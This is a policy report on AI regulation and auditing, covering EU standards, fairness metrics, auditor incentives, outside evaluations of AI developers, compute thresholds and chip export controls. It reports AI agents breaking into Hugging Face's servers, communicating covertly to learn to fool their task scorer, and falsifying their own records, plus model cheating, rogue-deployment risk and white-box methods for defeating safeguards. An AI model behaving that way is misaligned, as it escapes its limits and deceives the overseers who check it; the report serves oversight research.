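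OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The code was written faster partly because the task was easier. Its safety chapter concerns only the developers of the most capable models, while JTC 21 is writing standards for every company that sells a high-risk system, from hiring software to triage tools. A small group of chairs could also settle the code's wording without a vote of national bodies. And the safety chapter leaves one of the hardest decisions to the developers, since each signatory writes its own framework and sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, much as developers do under California's law.

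The code has a weaker legal effect than a standard. A developer can point to the code to show how it complies with the Act, but only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament notes. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

The Commission alone enforces the duties behind the code, whereas national authorities handle most enforcement for high-risk systems. It could not fine model developers during the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, so Meta can still be fined even though it refused to sign the code, and it has to show that it complies in some other way.

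### What a management certificate covers

The EU could have saved some time by adopting an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. This management standard requires an organisation to adopt a policy on AI, give named people responsibility for it, assess risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside certifier can check all this and issue a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with yearly follow-up audits.

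The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable as the AI Act's quality management standard. It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the aims they set for a management system. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the organisation's own plans, such as a delayed product launch. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a delayed launch might not count as a risk at all.

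A certificate also provides little information about any particular model. It covers how the triage company manages its AI, not how well the model sorts patients, so the company could earn one even if its model missed one in ten urgent patients. The company might also replace the model a year later and keep the certificate.

A hospital still learns something from the certificate, since a company without such a process would be less likely to notice that its model had got worse. But the hospital should ask for the miss rate as well. EN 18286 is also a management standard and has the same limitation, although it directs a company's procedures toward meeting the law rather than goals the company chooses.

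### Equal errors or equal meaning

Writing a standard for the model itself raises questions that testing cannot answer. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to flag benefit claims that contain mistakes, and every flag delays payment while staff investigate. Recent immigrants are new to the forms, and 50% of their claims contain a mistake, compared with 20% of other people's. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the claims that contain mistakes (its true-positive rate) and 20% of the correct ones (its false-positive rate).

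This seems fair, because anyone who files a correct claim has the same one-in-five chance of a delay, but the model's flags are right more often for immigrants than for the other group. Suppose each group files 1,000 claims. Of the immigrants' claims, 500 contain mistakes. The model flags 400 of those and 100 of the 500 correct claims, so 80% of its flags are right. Of the other group's claims, 200 contain mistakes. The model flags 160 of those and 160 of the 800 correct claims, so only half of its flags are right.

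A better model would not remove the conflict unless it stopped flagging correct claims altogether. The odds that a flagged claim contains a mistake are the odds before the flag multiplied by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

In this example the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The immigrants' odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%, and the other group's rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. If both groups have the same error rates, they have the same multiplier, so groups that start with different odds must end with different odds.

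The office could make flags equally reliable for both groups by lowering the false-positive rate for the other claimants to 5%. The model would then flag 160 of their claims with mistakes and 40 of their correct ones, so 80% of the flags would be right. But among people with correct claims, immigrants would be four times as likely as others to face a delay. A third rule would compare the share of all claims flagged in each group, as the American hiring guideline compares the shares of applicants selected. The original model fails that rule too, because it flags 50% of the immigrants' claims and 32% of the others'.

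A standard that required both equal error rates and equally reliable flags would therefore be impossible to meet whenever the groups differ in this way and the model makes false positives. A standard that only banned "unfair bias" would leave the choice to each company or auditor. The right choice depends on what a flag does to people. If it delays their rent money, equal error rates seem more important, because people who did nothing wrong then face the same risk of delay whichever group they belong to. If it leads to an offer of help with the form, the office may care more that flags are equally reliable, so that its staff spend their time on people who need help.

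The 50% and 20% may be misleading. If the office checked immigrants' claims more thoroughly in the past, it would have found more of their mistakes even if both groups made equally many. Statisticians can look for this problem and work out what each rule would do, but choosing a rule is a political decision, like choosing the triage limit. A standards committee could require companies to publish all three comparisons and leave the choice between them to elected officials. If the committee makes the choice, its membership matters a good deal.

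### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, took this issue to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It complained that AI standard-setting "remains heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants name their clients.

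The European Commission answered that it is reasonable for companies to take an active part, because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey of JTC 21, begun in March 2025, in which civil-society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Outsiders cannot check either side's account. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission has no official statistics. The membership list shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Even if outsiders could check the survey figure, it would not settle the dispute, because "independents" may include consultants with undisclosed clients, and a large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which few charities can afford.

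Public money makes up for some of this. On average, the EU gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These sums cover all their standards work, not just AI. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group and helped draft EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ECOS mostly just follows the AI work.

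Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced EN 18286, so large technology companies evidently do not control all of the standards work. But a small company that sells AI may want light duties as much as a large one does, and its customers may not. Patients, benefit claimants and other people whom AI is used to classify have to rely mainly on a few experts from consumer groups, unions and civil society to represent them.

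The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that anyone interested could register with a national standards body and ask to take part. But taking part requires a lot of time. The committee's May 2025 meeting in Stavanger, Norway, lasted four days and drew more than 160 people in person and online, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The detailed drafting goes on between meetings.

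Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude companies that make AI, along with their expertise. The objection is a good argument against banning these companies from the committee, but a weak one against disclosure, because an engineer could name an employer and still keep the seat.

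### Access to the text

Standards bodies sell their standards and hold the copyright in them, so people may have to pay to read rules that affect them. The EU's Court of Justice limited this practice on 5 March 2024. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of standards, including some on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. The court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore justified releasing them.

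The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only after citing them in the Official Journal. On that reading, the public gained a right to see EN 18286 in October 2026, after the experts had finished writing it. Drafts, minutes and agendas remain closed, and the Commission says it must refuse requests for them because disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. People can still comment on a draft during the enquiry, but they cannot see who argued for a clause or which alternatives the committee rejected.

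The law on this is less settled than the Commission's answer suggests. The court did not decide whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards and is working to involve civil society more. It also encourages the Commission to push standards bodies to be more open, and makes non-binding suggestions for doing so.

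In October the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards to replace the 2012 one. The proposal includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), a commentary from OpenForum Europe. That group promotes open-source software and welcomed the proposal. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. JTC 21 may well finish most of its AI standards under the old rules, since companies need them before December 2027.

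## Whether audits find faults and change what companies do

Audits check whether companies follow a standard. An audit can fail because the auditor misses a fault, or finds one but doesn't report it, and even a frank report achieves little if the company can ignore it. Audits of AI developers are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence on these failures comes from checks on factories, employers, medical devices, cars and company accounts.

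### An audit from start to finish

Brundage and colleagues set out how an audit of a frontier developer should work. Suppose a developer says that a filter stops its chatbot from helping anyone make nerve gas. The auditor first has to decide which systems to examine, because the developer may also run an internal version without the filter, or have built a special version for one customer. A favourable finding about the public chatbot could be correct and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and it is their main reason for auditing companies as a whole.

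The auditor then needs access to the model, the company's records and its staff. Testing the model with the filter switched off shows what someone who got past the filter could get from it. Records of past releases, and interviews with the people who approved them, show whether the company follows its written procedures when a deadline is close. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

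The auditor gathers evidence by repeating a sample of the company's tests, attacking the filter in ways the company did not choose, and checking that the model being tested is the one customers use. If the filter blocks 997 of 1,000 attempts, the auditor has to judge whether that is good enough by comparing it with the company's policy, the law and good practice in the industry.

Before publishing, the auditor lets the company correct factual errors but not change the conclusion. The public report explains what the auditor examined, how confident the auditor is and why. It may leave out secrets, but the company's board receives the full version.

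Even a correct audit opinion may be out of date within days, for instance if the developer loosens the filter or lets the chatbot run code. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions change. An auditor might review a company's safety culture once or twice a year, examine major releases and accidents as they happen, and use software to detect smaller changes in between.

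### What each assurance level can rule out

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that indicate how far a reader can trust such an opinion. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts from the company without checking.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | Faults it should catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, through queries, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
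| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and relevant records, with constant monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
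| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An auditor at the first two levels can catch a careless company but probably not a dishonest one. At level 2, the auditor can repeat the company's tests and confirm that managers followed the release procedure, but still has to assume that the sampled records are typical and that nobody is hiding a model. Brundage and colleagues intend level 4, which borrows from arms control, for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word.

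The cost estimates are very uncertain, but $1 million is only 0.01% of the $10 billion in AI spending that would help put a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The auditor's fee is therefore unlikely to be what keeps the largest developers at level 1. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 in the near future for the most advanced ones. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 if investment began soon.

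### What a tester outside the model misses

Many outside testers can only type prompts and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) explains why this shows so little. Suppose a model learned the recipe for a nerve agent during training, and its developer later trained it to refuse questions on the subject. A tester who sees a thousand refusals still can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or just declines to give it. A tester with white-box access, meaning access to the numbers inside the model, can retrain a copy on a few examples of compliance. If the copy then gives correct instructions, the original model had the knowledge all along, and someone who steals the model could extract it the same way.

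White-box access also speeds up the search for prompts that defeat a safeguard. The tester can calculate how a small change to each part of a prompt would alter the probability of a forbidden answer, and try the most promising change first. Without this access, a tester who changes a prompt usually gets another refusal, which gives no clue about what to try next.

Auditors cannot find some faults by examining the model alone. If a safety test's questions were in the training data, a good score means very little, and an auditor who can read the training records is much more likely to notice. Staff may know which tests the company ran but left out of its report. Casper and colleagues call access to such information "outside-the-box" access.

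Deeper access does not guarantee that an auditor will find a fault, because researchers cannot reliably work out how a model will behave from the numbers inside it. It also gives thieves another target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public AI models from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In May they tried to reach its internal data through a connection that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses (METR 2026). Developers therefore have a fair reason to keep auditors on company premises and computers, but less reason to refuse access altogether, because an auditor can analyse a model without taking a copy away.

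### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Access does not help if the auditor has a motive to keep quiet. The best evidence about auditors' motives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tried a different arrangement with 473 plants.

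The researchers randomly chose half of the plants, assigned auditors to them at random and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of sites. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke, but according to repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, so they seem more likely to have been invented than badly measured. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

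The plants' emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ from one another), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

This is unusually strong evidence, since random assignment rules out most other explanations. But the researchers changed how auditors were paid, how they were assigned and whether their visits were repeated all at once, so the effects of each can't be separated. An engineer with the right instrument could also repeat these auditors' measurements, but an auditor judging whether a model might deceive its developer has no such instrument, and a second auditor might honestly reach a different answer.

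### An audit that nobody has to pass

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, but the law sets no limit on how much the selection rates may differ.

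In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers ignored the law or were not covered by it. Some may not have used such a tool, and the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, so an employer could decide that its own tool was not covered.

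A December 2025 report by the state comptroller on the city's enforcement of the law says that the city agency in charge received only two complaints in two years. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know about, and when state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the right agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

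The law provides very little evidence about whether auditors can detect bias, because so few employers produced an audit. It does show how few audits employers produce when each company decides whether the rule applies to it and almost nobody checks that decision. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, so an employer with an embarrassing result might reasonably prefer to publish nothing.

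### When the company knows what is coming

The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. From 2001 PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland inspected the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder later told police that staff had hidden the evidence from the inspectors. French officials found the silicone in March 2010. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

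TÜV Rheinland mainly checked PIP's quality system and the design documents for the implants. Comparing the firm's silicone purchases with its production might have exposed the fraud, but in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body did not have to inspect devices, read business records or make surprise visits unless something suggested that a device might break the rules. New European legislation that year required surprise inspections of medical device makers at least once every five years.

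Volkswagen also knew in advance how its cars would be tested. Software in its diesel cars detected the fixed pattern of the official laboratory test and kept emissions low while it lasted. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. In 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. A BMW they tested mostly met the limit, which suggested that the road test was not causing the high readings.

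These engineers had no access to Volkswagen's software or staff. They succeeded because they measured the right thing under conditions the company had not prepared for. Volkswagen responded to their report by blaming technical problems and offering a software fix, but California's regulator retested the cars and found that they still failed. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the next year.

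Surprise tests are harder to arrange for AI, because a model may infer a test's purpose even when its developer has had no warning. But an auditor can wait until the company has finished work on a release before choosing to examine it, or compare test results with records of actual use.

### Checking the auditors

American companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, much as plants did in Gujarat. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved its accounts. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors re-examine a selection of audits each year. In 2024 they found that 39% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%.

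These numbers overstate how often auditors reach the wrong opinion, since inspectors pick many audits for their apparent risk and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct. But financial auditing is an old profession with detailed standards and examinations, and its members know that inspectors may check their work. If they still fall short this often, a new profession of AI auditors is unlikely to do better at first.

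Inspecting auditors seems to make them report more problems. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Some of their home governments prevented the US audit oversight board from inspecting the companies' auditors. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the result.

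Auditors can also find out in advance which of their audits will be inspected, which makes the inspections much less useful. Senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the US audit oversight board planned to inspect, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### What AI developers have let outsiders see

Outside reviewers of AI developers at first relied mostly on the company's word. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). That October, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. METR saw unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence, which led to several revisions of both the report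 and the review. METR's questions also helped Anthropic notice a misunderstanding among its staff about whether its training methods could make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Tests of the model would probably not have revealed this misunderstanding.

In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on AI that automates research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had given METR five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

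In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Testing the companies' public chatbots could not have revealed this.

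The most detailed investigation followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored their tasks.

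The investigation also shows that an audit depends heavily on who selects the evidence. During their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check what was still missing, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. They revised their report substantially because of the extra visits, so the audit would have been much worse if it had stopped after the planned two days.

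OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The investigators' report gives a formal start date of 26 June, but nearly all of their data came from 7 July or later. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI published its own report with a plan covering containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but the investigators had no mandate to judge whether the plan would work.

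### Conclusions without the evidence

Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators to work inside their companies for longer. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company itself understands.

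METR's first assessment under this arrangement shows the value and the limits of access. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In its private report, Anthropic was less sure and called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The public statement was probably not false, but it sounded more definite than the evidence allowed, and only someone who had read the private report could know that.

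In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

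Anthropic's reason is good if faster AI research is itself a danger. But the public then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, in a field where experts disagree about how to read the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argued in a personal capacity that talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. An accountant can keep a client's invoices secret because accountants agree on how to add them up. Until AI evaluators have similarly agreed methods, there is a strong case for publishing as much of their evidence as possible so that other experts can criticise it.

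Others doubt that METR is independent enough. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Its money comes from elsewhere, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because an accountant with such ties would have to step aside and because Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it likes. METR's critical reviews suggest that the ties have not silenced it. The objection about access is harder to answer, because an evaluator that depends on a company to invite it back has some reason to be tactful, even if the company doesn't pay it.

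### The dispute over three dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

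The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

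OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly right if someone broke a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Either way, the case is a problem for audits that rely on interviews, because employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably tell the next evaluator less, and the evaluator may never learn what was left out.

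Five weeks later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

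These terms at least let readers see where evidence is missing. But they give OpenAI considerable power over what employees' testimony can contribute, and Mowshowitz argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Which conditions matter

An audit's success doesn't always depend on access to the company. Outside engineers exposed Volkswagen's fraud by measuring the harm directly at the exhaust pipe, while PIP's certifier missed a fraud from inside the factory. Nobody can measure most of the serious risks from AI that directly before an accident, so auditors have to rely much more on what the company shows them. Surprise checks help whether or not auditors can measure the harm directly, because it is hard for a company to be ready for every possible question all the time.

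Who chooses an auditor probably matters more than who pays. Donors pay for METR's work, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the developer still decides which auditors to admit, what they may examine and whether they can come back. In Gujarat the researchers chose and paid the auditors instead of the plants. A regulator or a common fund could do something similar for AI, even with few auditors, by assigning them to developers and rotating them every year or two. Developers would then have to accept auditors whose security they had not vetted, so the regulator would need to vet it.

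Repeat checks have the most consistent record. They exposed the false readings in Gujarat, the failures of New York's enforcement and the weakness of Volkswagen's software fix. This evidence is partly circular, because without a second check nobody finds out that the first was bad. For AI, a second team could repeat a small random part of the first team's work, without the first team knowing in advance which part. Brundage and colleagues propose a further step, an accounting-style oversight board that could take away AI auditors' accreditation.

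Repeat checks change a company's conduct only if a bad result harms the company. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and American regulators could keep Volkswagen's new diesels off the market. METR can publish a critical report, which may embarrass a developer or worry its customers. That has been enough to get reports rewritten and more data released. It would do little to restrain a developer that had billions of dollars at stake in a release and disagreed with the auditor about the danger.

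### Too few auditors

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take six people four months, or two person-years. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each needed four such assessments a year, auditors would need about 48 full-time specialists. That is a small number for an audit firm, but together they need to understand model training, security, biology and company management, and the developers want to hire the same people. A developer might also buy the auditor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, an interpretability company that is now one of its outside assessors. Goodfire reportedly declined.

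Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors subcontract specialised work, and that governments protect auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice from some legal risks. These measures would help, but they would not produce experienced auditors quickly.

AI can do some of the work. In 2025, METR used it to review GPT-5's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The Hugging Face investigators relied on it heavily. They spent roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI on agents that read millions of words and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without this help.

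The investigators also found the AI agents they used unreliable. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators' agents all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents under investigation had also learned to falsify parts of their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsifications, though all those the investigators found were small tests.

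Using another developer's model as the auditing tool would reduce the risk that the tool shares the faults of the model it examines, but a company may not want to send its secrets to a rival. Auditors could also measure a tool's reliability before trusting it. They might add 100 transcripts with known faults to the collection and count how many the tool flags. If it flags 80, they can expect it to miss about a fifth of similar faults, but they will not know how well it detects faults that nobody thought to include.

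## Whether rules can reach those who try to avoid them

Auditors can check only the developers that a law covers. A developer who wants to avoid audits might train a model just below the legal threshold, train it in another country, or start from a model that someone else has published. Whether rules can reach such a developer depends largely on how much computation a dangerous model needs and whether governments can find the machines that supply it.

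### What a compute threshold measures

American frontier laws and bills apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer can estimate the figure for its own model before training starts:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. For each token, the computer performs two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶, which is just above the American threshold.

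The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach it on the same 17 trillion tokens. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can add smaller models. Models do not suddenly become dangerous at either threshold. A lower threshold covers more models that could be dangerous, but it also requires paperwork from more developers, including some well behind the leaders.

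Both thresholds exclude the computation that a model uses after training. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. If the model uses ten million tokens instead, it does 10,000 times as much computation and may solve problems that it otherwise couldn't, but its training total stays the same.

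A developer can also train a small model on a large model's outputs, which is called distillation. Suppose the trillion-parameter model writes two trillion tokens of examples, and the developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on them. Writing the examples takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations and the training takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. Even if a rule counted both, the total would be 5.2 × 10²⁴, about half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one. The small model may not match the large one, but it can gain abilities that would have taken far more computation to learn from ordinary text.

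Better training methods cause a slower version of the same problem. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the European threshold in the third year. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more firms, and smaller ones, every year. A threshold works reasonably well for choosing which models to examine more closely, but a regulator shouldn't ignore a model just because it falls below the threshold, and so also needs the power to add one that does alarmingly well in tests.

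### Why chips are a point of control

An H100, the Nvidia chip that is a common yardstick for AI computing, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days and roughly 40 megawatts of electricity. A building full of chips is hard to hide and expensive to move, unlike a file of model weights, which anyone can copy.

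Few companies can make such chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. A rule that binds Nvidia therefore affects much of the world's AI development, at least for a few more years. It has less effect on models that already exist, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

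### Export licences and how well they work

Export licences are the oldest of these controls. Since October 2022, American companies have needed the Commerce Department's permission to sell advanced AI chips to China. The department tightened the rules a year later but has since loosened them. Under a January 2026 rule, officials consider licence applications case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which could allow exports of up to one million chips, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

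Many chips reach China without a licence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. If one developer could gather 660,000 in one place, it could carry out more than twenty training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

The range is so wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduces the total. It then scales the result up by assuming that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. A separate estimate, based on what sellers inside China offer, is similar. Trade statistics also support the estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and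 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

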